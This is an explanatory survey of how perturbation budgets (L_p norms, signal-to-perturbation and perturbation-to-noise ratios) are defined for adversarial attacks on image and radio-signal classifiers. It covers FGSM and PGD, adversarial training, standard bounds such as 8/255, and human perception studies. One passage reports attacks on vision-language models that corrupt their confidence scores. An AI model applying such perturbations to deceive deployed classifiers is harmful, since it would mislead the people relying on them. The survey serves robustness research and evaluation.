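# Perturbation budgets in adversarial machine learning: norm bounds and signal-energy ratios

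## What a perturbation budget consists of

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a trained machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The input is usually written as a vector x and the perturbation as a vector δ of the same length, so the model receives x + δ. The definition has to limit δ, because otherwise anyone could change a classifier's answer by replacing the whole input with another one. The perturbation budget is the limit on which perturbations an attacker may use.

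Every result about an attack or a defence depends on such a rule. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) lists the robustness claims of published models and gives a bound with each accuracy figure. One model keeps 89.6% accuracy on handwritten digits if no pixel moves by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another keeps 67.9% on small colour photographs if the whole change has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. Image researchers usually state absolute bounds like these, as a rough stand-in for what people can see. Radio researchers usually state a power ratio, because the absolute level of a radio signal matters less than its relative level.

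### An image and a radio signal

The best-known image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They raised or lowered each colour value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, and the classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon. That amount corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts pixel values to real numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020) presents the panda alongside a radio example, in which a small perturbation makes a classifier identify a QPSK signal as 16-QAM. QPSK and 16-QAM are modulation schemes, ways of encoding data in a radio wave, that use four and sixteen symbols respectively. Recognising the scheme from received samples is called modulation classification.

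In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) perturbed a stretch of 128 IQ samples, which are pairs of numbers (in-phase and quadrature) that represent a radio signal at each instant. The signal used BPSK, a modulation scheme with two opposite symbols. After they added a perturbation with one tenth of the signal's energy, BPSK was no longer the classifier's top answer.

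The panda's 0.007 is the size of the change to each entry, in the units of the model's input. The radio figure of one tenth is a ratio of two totals, so it has no units. Comparing the two numbers doesn't show which attack is stronger.

### Norms, energy and decibels

Most image work measures δ with an L_p norm, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as

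‖v‖_p = (|v_1|^p + |v_2|^p + … + |v_n|^p)^(1/p).

The L_1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and the L_2 norm is Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry increasingly determines the norm, and L_∞ is the size of that entry. L_0 counts the nonzero entries. It is not a true norm, because doubling a vector doubles every true norm but leaves this count unchanged. The symbol ε stands for the largest norm that a budget allows. Attacks under L_0 produce sparse perturbations, and *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes perturbations as increasingly dense from L_0 through L_1 and L_2 to L_∞.

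A value of ε means little without the scale of the input. Carlini and Wagner use pixel values between 0 and 1, so one step of an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The same step is 0.007 after GoogLeNet's conversion of pixel values. The definition of an entry also varies. For L_0, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. In radio, the I and Q values are separate real numbers, and if each moves by ε, the complex sample moves by √2 ε.

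Signal engineers start from energy, the sum of the squared sample values, which is the squared L_2 norm. Power is energy divided by the number of samples n, and RMS (root mean square) is the square root of power, so the L_2 norm is √n times the RMS. These terms are sometimes mixed up in the literature. Carlini and Wagner describe L_2 distance as "root-mean-square", and Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, put a "power budget" P_max on ‖δ‖_2², which is an energy. If all inputs have the same length, the quantities in each pair differ only by a constant factor.

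Power ratios usually appear in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A factor of 10 is 10 dB, a factor of 100 is 20 dB, and equal powers give 0 dB. Three ratios recur:

- Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is signal power over background-noise power.
- Signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) is signal power over perturbation power, so a higher value means a weaker perturbation.
- Perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is perturbation power over background-noise power.

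*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) proposed PNR and PSR. PSR is the inverse of SPR, so its value in decibels is the same with the opposite sign. Any two of PNR, SNR and SPR determine the third, because PNR = SNR − SPR in decibels. For example, a perturbation with an SPR of 20 dB in a signal with an SNR of 10 dB has a PNR of −10 dB, so its power is a tenth of the noise power.

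### One energy, two shapes

A four-sample signal can show how these measures differ. Let x = (1, −1, 1, −1), which has energy 4, power 1 and RMS 1. The two perturbations to compare are a flat one, δ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and a spike, δ = (0.2, 0, 0, 0).

| Measure | Flat perturbation | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 | 4 | 1 |
| L_1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L_2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L_∞ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.04 |
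| Power | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SPR | 20 dB | 20 dB |
| Peak-to-RMS ratio | 1 | 2 |

Any budget on L_2, energy, power or SPR either admits both the flat perturbation and the spike or excludes both. An L_∞ budget with ε = 0.1 admits only the flat perturbation, while an L_1 budget with ε = 0.2 or an L_0 budget of one changed entry admits only the spike. The peak-to-RMS ratio, a vector's largest absolute entry divided by its RMS, measures how concentrated the perturbation is.

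For a given input, an L_2 bound and an energy bound are the same rule in different units. These four statements admit exactly the same perturbations:

- ‖δ‖_2 ≤ ε
- energy of δ ≤ ε²
- power of δ ≤ ε²/n
- SPR ≥ 10 log₁₀(‖x‖_2² / ε²)

The listed measures differ only in the divisor, which goes from none to the number of samples to the signal's own energy. *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense* (Hameed, György and Gündüz, 2019) reports one budget in several of these forms. Its signal blocks have 128 complex samples and an average power of 1, so each block has an energy of 128. The L_2 bound of ε = 3 corresponds to a perturbation energy of 9, which is about 7% of the block's energy, or an SPR of about 11.5 dB.

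Changing the divisor cannot turn an L_∞ bound into an energy bound, because the two bounds allow differently shaped sets of perturbations. When δ has four entries, the perturbations with L_2 norm up to 0.2 form a ball, and those with L_∞ norm up to 0.1 form a cube that fits inside the ball and touches its surface only at the corners. The flat perturbation is one of those corners, while the spike lies on the ball's surface, well outside the cube.

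### The four choices in a budget

Choosing p is one of four decisions that together make up a budget, and papers do not always state the other three.

The reference is what the size of δ is measured against, which can be the signal, the noise or nothing. If a receiver amplifies everything by a factor of two, the L_2 norm of δ in the four-sample example rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and exceeds a bound of 0.2, while the SPR stays at 20 dB. Hameed and colleagues deliberately rescale in this way, multiplying the sum of the signal and δ by a constant to meet the transmitter's power limit. This changes the L_2 norm of δ but not its ratio to the signal. If the noise power rises tenfold and the signal stays the same, a fixed PNR lets the perturbation power rise tenfold, but a fixed SPR does not.

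How a budget is averaged determines how much the attacker can concentrate the change. An L_∞ bound limits each entry separately, so an attacker cannot exceed it on one entry by changing another less. An L_2 or power bound on each example allows that trade within the example. An average over a dataset also hides differences between examples. Adding the flat perturbation to x gives an SPR of 20 dB, while adding it to a quieter signal, (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), whose energy is 1, gives 14 dB. Dividing the average signal energy by the average perturbation energy gives 18 dB for the pair. Unit-energy normalisation, which rescales every input to the same energy or average power, removes the discrepancy if it comes before the attacker sets the size of δ.

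The last decision is where to measure the perturbation. In the standard image setting, the attacker edits the model's input directly, so there is only one place to measure. A radio attacker normally has to transmit the perturbation, and Adesina and colleagues point out that the channel can weaken it and change its direction on the way. Flowers and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have direct access to the classifier's input, those who add the perturbation at the signal's own transmitter, and those who send it from a separate device.

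Kim and colleagues studied an adversary that transmits from a separate device. In their model the receiver gets H_t x + H_a δ + noise, where the matrices H_t and H_a describe the channels from the transmitter and from the adversary. The bound P_max applies to δ as the adversary sends it, but the classifier responds to H_a δ. In simulations at an SNR of 10 dB, a perturbation designed without regard to H_a was little more effective at low PNR than no attack. Researchers who report a PNR therefore need to state whether they measured the perturbation power at the adversary or at the receiver. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs* (2023) defines PNR using the received perturbation power.

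Four of the budgets above break down as follows.

| Work | Measure of size | Reference | Averaging | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | L_∞ | none | none; each entry on its own | model input |
| Flowers and colleagues, direct access | energy | signal | average energy per symbol | model input |
| Hameed and colleagues | L_2 | none, but signal power is 1 | block of 128 samples | transmitter |
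| Kim and colleagues | squared L_2 | none for the bound; noise in the results | one example | adversary's transmitter |

A budget may also include side conditions. Image attacks normally require every entry of x + δ to stay between 0 and 1, the range of valid pixel values.

### How attacks use a budget

The panda perturbation came from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, the error score that training tries to reduce, with respect to each entry of the input. The gradient shows whether raising that entry would raise or lower the loss. FGSM discards the gradient's size, keeps its sign, and moves every entry by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

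δ = ε · sign(∇_x L).

If no entry of the gradient is exactly zero, the result is a corner of the L_∞ cube. Its energy is then nε² for n real entries, regardless of the gradient's values. This is why Flowers and colleagues could use a single formula to scale an L_∞ attack to any power ratio.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Whenever a step leaves the allowed set, the attacker projects the point back into it. Under L_∞, projection clips each entry of δ to [−ε, ε], and under L_2 it shrinks δ to length ε. Under L_0, Pintor and colleagues keep the entries of largest absolute value and set the rest to zero. Because the attacker increases the loss rather than descending it, *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021), which applies an L_∞ bound to radio signals, calls the name a misnomer and writes "PGA", with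 an A for ascent.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) puts both methods in a common framework, defining the budget as a set S of allowed perturbations and the attack as the search for the δ in S with the highest loss. FGSM tries to find this maximum in one step and PGD searches more thoroughly, but neither is guaranteed to find it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no other attack using only gradients will do much better. The restarts are decent evidence for this on the two image datasets they tried, but a model that resists PGD may still fail on another perturbation in S.

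Maximising damage within S is the *fixed-budget* form of the attack problem. The *minimum-size* form is to find the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. Suppose a classifier changes its answer for the earlier four-sample signal once the entries of δ add up to 0.3. The flat perturbation adds up to 0.4 and succeeds, while the spike adds up to 0.2 and fails at the same SPR. Under a fixed L_∞ budget of 0.1, the flat perturbation is the most damaging, and FGSM finds it in one step. A minimum-size attack would find (0.075, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075), which has the smallest possible L_∞ norm and also the smallest L_2 norm, 0.15. Minimising the L_0 norm would instead give a single nonzero entry of 0.3.

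*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that the results of fixed-budget attacks typically lie on the boundary of the allowed set. The damage is not always greatest there. A larger budget contains every perturbation of a smaller one, so the worst possible damage cannot fall as ε rises, but the damage from a method that always goes to the boundary can. Flowers and colleagues saw this with a 16-QAM signal, where extra perturbation energy did not always help the attacker. Sadeghi and Larsson avoid the problem with a bisection search. For each wrong label, they fix a direction from the gradient and repeatedly halve the interval of possible lengths to find the shortest one that works. They then keep the label that needs the shortest perturbation. Pintor and colleagues instead adjust ε during the attack, raising it while the model still classifies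 the input correctly and lowering it once the model is wrong.

Fixed-budget and minimum-size attacks lead to different statistics. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at ε as the share of examples for which the attack succeeds with a perturbation no larger than ε. Minimum-size attacks are usually reported with a median, the budget at which half the attacks succeed. A success rate at one ε doesn't give the rate at other budgets, whereas a minimum-size run gives the whole curve of accuracy against ε without another attack. *σ-zero* (2024), for instance, compares its minimum-size L_0 attack with fixed-budget attacks by discarding every perturbation that changes more than k features.

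The curve depends on how well the attack searches for the smallest perturbation, so a published minimum is an upper limit on the true one. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) re-evaluated 12 robust models with an attack whose loss function, optimiser and step sizes can vary, and found smaller perturbations than earlier evaluations had.

A minimum-size perturbation is also unreliable over the air, because it leaves the input barely on the wrong side of the classifier's decision boundary, and random noise can push it back. Flowers and colleagues argue that such attacks will not work once the signal passes through a random channel. Kim and colleagues use both forms in one attack. They search for the wrong label that needs the smallest perturbation, then transmit in that direction at the full P_max.

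## How norm bounds came into use for images

Image researchers first used norms to report how small a successful perturbation could be, and only later to limit what an attacker may do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested a common assumption about smoothness: that a classifier which labels an image correctly also gives the right label to every image within some small distance of it. They looked for counterexamples by choosing a wrong label l for an image x and searching for the δ that would

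minimise ‖δ‖_2 subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where f is the classifier. This is the minimum-size form of the attack problem. An exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for label l, and searched for a weight at which the classifier gave that label. Their formal description starts from the L_2 norm without arguing for it against other norms.

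"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports the size of the perturbation δ as the RMS change per pixel, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, it gives the average distortion that brought each of six classifiers to 0% accuracy on the training images. The averages ranged from 0.058, for a small network with two hidden layers, to 0.14, for a linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. Multiplying by the square root of the number of pixels, which is 28, converts these figures to L_2 norms of about 1.6 and 3.9. For AlexNet, which classifies the much larger photographs of ImageNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065. If the same formula and scale apply, that is about 1.7 steps of an 8-bit image.

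These numbers were measurements, and the search set no upper limit on δ. Szegedy and colleagues described the changes as hardly perceptible and published the images for readers to inspect.

### Pixel precision and the L_∞ norm

Goodfellow and colleagues argued for a specific norm based on how cameras and files store images. An 8-bit image has 256 levels for each value, so it discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range. If every entry of δ is smaller than that, the sensor or file would discard the difference between x and x + δ, so a classifier should treat the two the same way. This condition applies to each entry separately, so it bounds the largest one: ‖δ‖_∞ < ε, with ε small enough for the sensor or storage format to discard. An L_2 bound would not express the same idea, because an attacker could put the whole change into one pixel, where anyone could see it.

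The same paper explains why classifiers fail this test. A linear classifier computes a score w·x from weights w, and a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Under an L_∞ bound of ε, the attacker changes the score most by moving every entry by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then changes by εnm, where n is the number of entries and m is the average absolute weight. With 3,072 entries, an average absolute weight of 0.1 and ε = 1/255, the score changes by about 1.2, whereas moving one entry would change it by about 0.0004. The total change grows with the size of the image, while the L_∞ norm stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. FGSM is the same calculation with the network's gradient in place of w.

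Strictly, the precision argument covers only changes that would be lost when an image is stored. The panda's perturbation is one whole step, so an 8-bit file can hold it, and it is at the very edge of what the argument supports. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner later made the Inception v3 network misclassify ImageNet images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Budgets of several steps need some other justification.

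### The scale of the panda's 0.007

Goodfellow and colleagues use an ε of 0.007, which equals one 8-bit step after GoogLeNet converts the pixel values, but they do not state the range of the converted values. It can't be 0 to 1, because one step would then be 0.0039. If one step is 0.007, the range is about 1.8 wide. A range from −1 to 1 gives a step of 0.0078, which fits if they truncated the number to three decimals instead of rounding it. In either case, the perturbation is 1/255 on the 0-to-1 scale of later work, an eighth of the 8/255 that became the usual bound for small photographs. Copying ε = 0.007 into code that uses the 0-to-1 scale would make the attack almost twice as strong as the original.

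The paper's other two values of ε are measured on different scales. On MNIST, with pixels from 0 to 1, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, which they justified by the content of the images rather than by 8-bit storage. The digits are almost binary, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier ought to tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide, and people can still read the altered digits. FGSM at this ε gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network 89.4%. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 0.1 and got an error rate of 87.15%. They had preprocessed those images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range.

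### Three norms in common use

By 2016 different groups were using different norms. Szegedy and colleagues had minimised L_2, Goodfellow and colleagues had argued for L_∞, and work on defensive distillation, a method of retraining a network on its own softened outputs, had relied mainly on L_0. Carlini and Wagner built an attack for each of the three, because most earlier work had used one of them and because defensive distillation, the defence they wanted to break, was said to be secure under two. Against distilled networks, their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, while earlier attacks had succeeded on 0.5%.

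They wrote that they "pass no judgement" on which norm is best, and they left the construction of a better distance measure to future research. They didn't need an answer for their purpose, because refuting a claim of security under L_∞ requires an attack that stays within the L_∞ bound, whether or not L_∞ matches what people see. However, this practice means that a norm can remain in use simply because somebody once made a security claim using it.

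### The norm ball as a training objective

Ordinary training looks for model parameters θ that make the average loss on clean examples small. Mądry and colleagues replaced that goal with

min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where y is the correct label, L is the loss and S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice they ran PGD on each training example, replaced the example with the perturbed version it produced, and then updated θ as usual. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, supports the update: under its assumptions, the gradient at the worst δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Those assumptions do not strictly hold for the networks in question, and PGD only approximates the worst δ, but the adversarial loss fell steadily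 in their experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM examples on MNIST, which cut the error rate on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that training with FGSM alone fails at large ε. One-step attacks produce such a narrow set of perturbations that the network learns to recognise them but remains vulnerable to PGD. PGD training also requires a large enough network. Some of the small networks they trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

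"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) defined a set S of allowed perturbations, intended to capture perceptual similarity between images. For S, the paper used the L_∞ ball, the cube of all perturbations δ with no entry larger than ε in absolute value. It described this as a natural choice that others had recently studied, and called richer notions of similarity an important direction for research. The models were trained on adversarial examples generated by projected gradient descent (PGD). The MNIST attack used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01, while the CIFAR-10 attack used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Against the paper's strongest PGD attacks, the MNIST model kept 89.3% accuracy and the CIFAR-10 model kept 45.8%, compared with 87.3% for the CIFAR-10 model on clean images.

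In this formulation ε becomes part of the model's design. Mądry and colleagues tested their models at a range of budgets and found that accuracy held up for every ε below the training value, but the MNIST model's accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. A tester who picks a different ε is therefore measuring something the model was never trained to do, which ties later evaluations to the value the trainer chose.

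### Where the standard values come from

Four values now dominate: L_∞ bounds of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an L_2 bound of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Only the MNIST bound has anything like a published rationale, and that rationale was for 0.25. Mądry and colleagues give no reason for raising it to 0.3. They do point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey and fool every classifier. They were responding to an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attacker. A bound of 0.3 is well below 0.5 but still allows large changes to the image.

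Mądry and colleagues give no reason for 8/255 on CIFAR-10 either, and the value spread quickly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, six of them on CIFAR-10. Five of the six, including the method of Mądry and colleagues, claimed robustness at an L_∞ distance of 0.031, which is 8/256 to three decimals. The sixth claimed 0.015. Researchers had not settled on a bound for other datasets. One ImageNet defence also used 0.031, about twice today's bound, and another used an L_2 measure of 0.005 that Athalye and colleagues normalised by the number of pixels.

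The other two values are harder to trace. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes both from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, and doesn't derive them. Image size is a plausible reason for a smaller ε on ImageNet. A 224 by 224 colour input has 150,528 entries, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. At equal ε, a perturbation that uses the full bound on every entry therefore has seven times the L_2 norm. Halving ε to 4/255 reduces the factor to 3.5. The difficulty of adversarial training may also have been a reason, as Athalye and colleagues note that researchers had struggled to make it work at ImageNet's scale.

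The L_2 bound of 0.5 corresponds to an RMS change of 0.009 on a CIFAR-10 image, or 2.3 steps of the 8-bit scale. A perturbation that changes every colour value by the full L_∞ bound of 8/255 has an L_2 norm of 1.74. Bunzel therefore treats the L_2 bound as the weaker threat, although neither set of allowed perturbations contains the other. The L_2 bound lets an attacker change a single colour value by as much as 0.5, about 16 times the L_∞ limit.

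### Why the values persisted

Norm bounds are cheap to enforce. Under L_∞ the projection step of PGD is a single line of code,

δ ← max(−ε, min(δ, ε)).

The iterative attack in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) already moved each pixel by 1 at a time and clipped the result to within ε of the original. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, attribute PGD's near-universal use as a benchmark partly to this standardised projection, along with PGD's moderate computing requirements and its strength. A budget based on human perception would replace the clipping step with a model of perception, and the attack would have to stay within that model's limits at every iteration.

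A norm ball also allows proofs of robustness. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation under L_∞ shifts the score by exactly ε‖w‖_1. If the score is further than that from the decision threshold, no allowed perturbation can change the predicted class. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this to a logistic regression model that separates the digits 3 and 7. FGSM finds the worst case for such a model, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

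Deep networks have no such formula. Mądry and colleagues point out that a small loss for every δ in S would amount to a guarantee, but resistance to PGD does not establish that the loss is small for every δ. Carlini and Wagner observed in 2016 that all attempts to prove lower bounds on the robustness of neural networks had required approximations. Work on such proofs continued, and two ICLR 2018 defences that Athalye and colleagues did not test were presented as provably secure. Such proofs need a set S with an exact mathematical description, such as a norm ball, rather than an informal one such as "changes that nobody would notice".

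The third attraction of norm bounds was that they made results easier to compare. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, warned that high accuracy under attack can result from either a robust model or a badly programmed attack. Their library supplied shared implementations, and they asked researchers to report its version number, the attack and every parameter value. Their sample sentence describes FGSM with "eps of 0.3". But the library left data preparation to its users, so ε values were comparable only if everyone scaled the pixels in the same way.

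Athalye and colleagues showed that, without strong common tests, a defence can seem more robust than it is. Seven of the nine defences they examined worked by making gradients useless to the attacker, sometimes unintentionally. They broke six of these completely and one partially, always within the budget stated in the defence's paper. They explain that an attacker who exceeds the budget can often find imperceptible adversarial examples, but that these would not refute the original claim. RobustBench later fixed the dataset, the norm, ε and the attack, so that only the model varies. As a result, a researcher who trains at another ε, however well justified, has few published results to compare with.

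There may also be a statistical reason why 8/255 survived. Liu and colleagues ran four attacks at six L_∞ budgets against a CIFAR-10 network that its trainers had hardened with PGD at 8/255:

| ε | Success rate of PGD | Range across the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.5% | 31.5–33.2% |
| 8/255 | 56.6% | 56.3–58.8% |
| 12/255 | 78.8% | 77.3–80.2% |
| 16/255 | 92.1% | 90.9–92.9% |
| 20/255 | 97.8% | 97.1–98.3% |
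| 24/255 | 99.4% | 99.3–99.6% |

At 24/255, the network misclassifies almost every attacked image, so success rates are too high to separate good attacks from mediocre ones. At 8/255, success rates can still rise or fall. This makes 8/255 useful for ranking attacks, but doesn't make it the right limit on a real attacker. On this network, the choice of budget also affects the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Moving from 8/255 to 12/255 adds 22 percentage points to PGD's success rate, while the best and worst attacks at 8/255 differ by 2.5 points.

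### Robust accuracy at the standard values

In July 2026, Bunzel collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The leaderboard measures robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under attack. It uses AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes.

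| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 20 | 76.4% | 87.3% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.1% | 44.8% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet, L_∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |

On CIFAR-10 under L_∞, the best accuracy under attack has risen by about 29 points from the 45.8% of Mądry and colleagues. This probably understates the progress, because AutoAttack is a harder test than the 20-step PGD they used. The leading model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack. It misclassifies 6.4% without any attack, so the perturbations account for the other 18%. Robustness also reduces ordinary accuracy. Bunzel puts the best conventional classifiers at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most recent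 model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so researchers may have obtained better results since.

All of these percentages would change with a different ε. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network with PGD training has an accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 of 47.0% at 8/255, 33.3% at 12/255, 22.3% at 16/255 and 11.5% at 32/255. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 10%.

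Recent studies mostly keep to the established values. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses 8/255 by default on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reports results for AutoAttack and older attacks. Liu and colleagues also use 8/255 for their main L_∞ comparison, but for L_2 they use 1.0, twice the RobustBench bound of 0.5. Raising the L_2 bound from 0.5 to 1.0 nearly doubles PGD's success rate against the network in the table of budgets above, from 36.5% of images to 71.1%.

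In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) also used the CIFAR-10 bound, an L_∞ limit of 8/255, to attack four vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The attacks changed only the confidence score that a system might use to decide whether to trust an answer, and left the answer itself the same word for word. In one test, the accuracy of the answers that passed a confidence filter fell from 74.4% to 18.2%. The researchers kept every pixel within both the bound and the valid range, saved the result as an 8-bit image and checked the attack again on the saved version. Since 8/255 is a whole number of 8-bit steps, rounding the perturbed version of an 8-bit image cannot push any pixel over the limit.

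## Whether a small norm means a change people do not notice

Image papers often present a norm bound as a limit on what people can see. This combines two claims:

- People notice nothing inside the bound. If ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε, a viewer cannot tell x + δ from x.
- The bound contains every change that people fail to notice. If a viewer cannot tell x + δ from x, then ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) calls a visible change within the norm bound a false acceptance and an unnoticed change outside it a false rejection. A false acceptance wastes an attacker's effort, because a human inspector would catch the altered image. A false rejection misleads defenders, who may assume that an inspector would always catch a change with such a large norm.

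Few researchers had checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers did, and the rest gave no reason. The original argument for L_∞ was based on 8-bit image storage, not human vision. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls L_∞ "a reasonable but arbitrary choice", since what people see also depends on how many pixels change.

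### Unnoticed changes with large norms

A change can exceed the usual norm bounds even though people would not notice it, and the clearest examples are small movements of the whole picture. Suppose a 32 by 32 colour picture, with a black left half and a white right half, shifts one pixel to the right. One column of 32 pixels turns from white to black, so 96 colour values change by the full range. The L_∞ norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual bound of 8/255, and the L_2 norm is √96, or 9.8, about 20 times the usual 0.5. Most people would not notice the shift without the original beside it.

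Real photographs can also look very similar while being far apart in norm. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) reports the L_1, L_2 and L_∞ distances between every CIFAR-10 test image and a scaled, rotated and translated copy. The copies look very similar to the originals, but no pair falls within the usual bounds.

Classifiers do make mistakes on such images. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that small rotations and translations alone can significantly reduce accuracy. Some later networks are robust by design to cyclic shifts, in which pixels pushed off one side reappear on the other. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) found that realistic one-pixel shifts, which imitate a slight turn of the camera, could still fool these networks 11% of the time. The paper's method brought the figure for state-of-the-art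 models below 5%, while lowering accuracy by 1%.

A larger ε would not solve the problem, because the L_∞ bound would need ε = 1 to include the shifted black-and-white picture, and ε = 1 includes every possible image.

### Visible changes with small norms

Changes that people notice but that have a small L_2 norm are easy to find. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared MNIST digits from different classes and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L_2 and 19.9 apart in L_1. Noise that moves each of the 784 pixels by 0.3 leaves a digit readable, yet its L_2 norm is 8.4 and its L_1 norm is 235. An L_2 or L_1 bound that allows this noise therefore lets an attacker replace the 7 with the 9. Under L_∞, the noise is the smaller change, with a norm of 0.3, while the two digits differ by 0.996 at some pixel.

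The advantage of L_∞ for telling digits apart does not show that people miss changes within an L_∞ bound. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that every L_p norm treats all pixels alike, whereas people pay more attention to some of them, such as those that form edges. Removing a few important edges can change what a viewer sees even when the norm of the change is small.

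### When people first notice a change

In *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed human participants small images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 with perturbations measured in L_0, L_2 and L_∞. Participants sometimes assigned different classes to two altered versions of an image that were equally far from the original, so equal norms do not even guarantee that people will recognise the same thing in both.

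Sen and colleagues credit this study but note that it covered only three norms at chosen radii and asked people to classify thumbnails. People notice changes in a normal-sized picture well before they mistake its subject.

Their own experiment measured the point at which people first notice a change. They used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, at 299 by 299 pixels. In each trial, a participant pressed an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation step by step, and submitted the picture once it looked just noticeably different from the original. There were 30 trials, ten perturbations for each photograph, plus four that tested attention. The researchers enrolled 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 42 who passed every attention test.

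Eight of the ten patterns moved a chosen set of colour values by the same amount, up if the value was below 128 and down otherwise. These are some of the medians, in steps of the 8-bit scale:

| Picture | Part of the picture changed | Colour values changed | Median step at which people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | all three colours of scattered pixels | 288 | 31 |
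| Panda | central square, all colours | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Cat | red values of scattered pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | small central rectangle, all colours | 288 | 35 |
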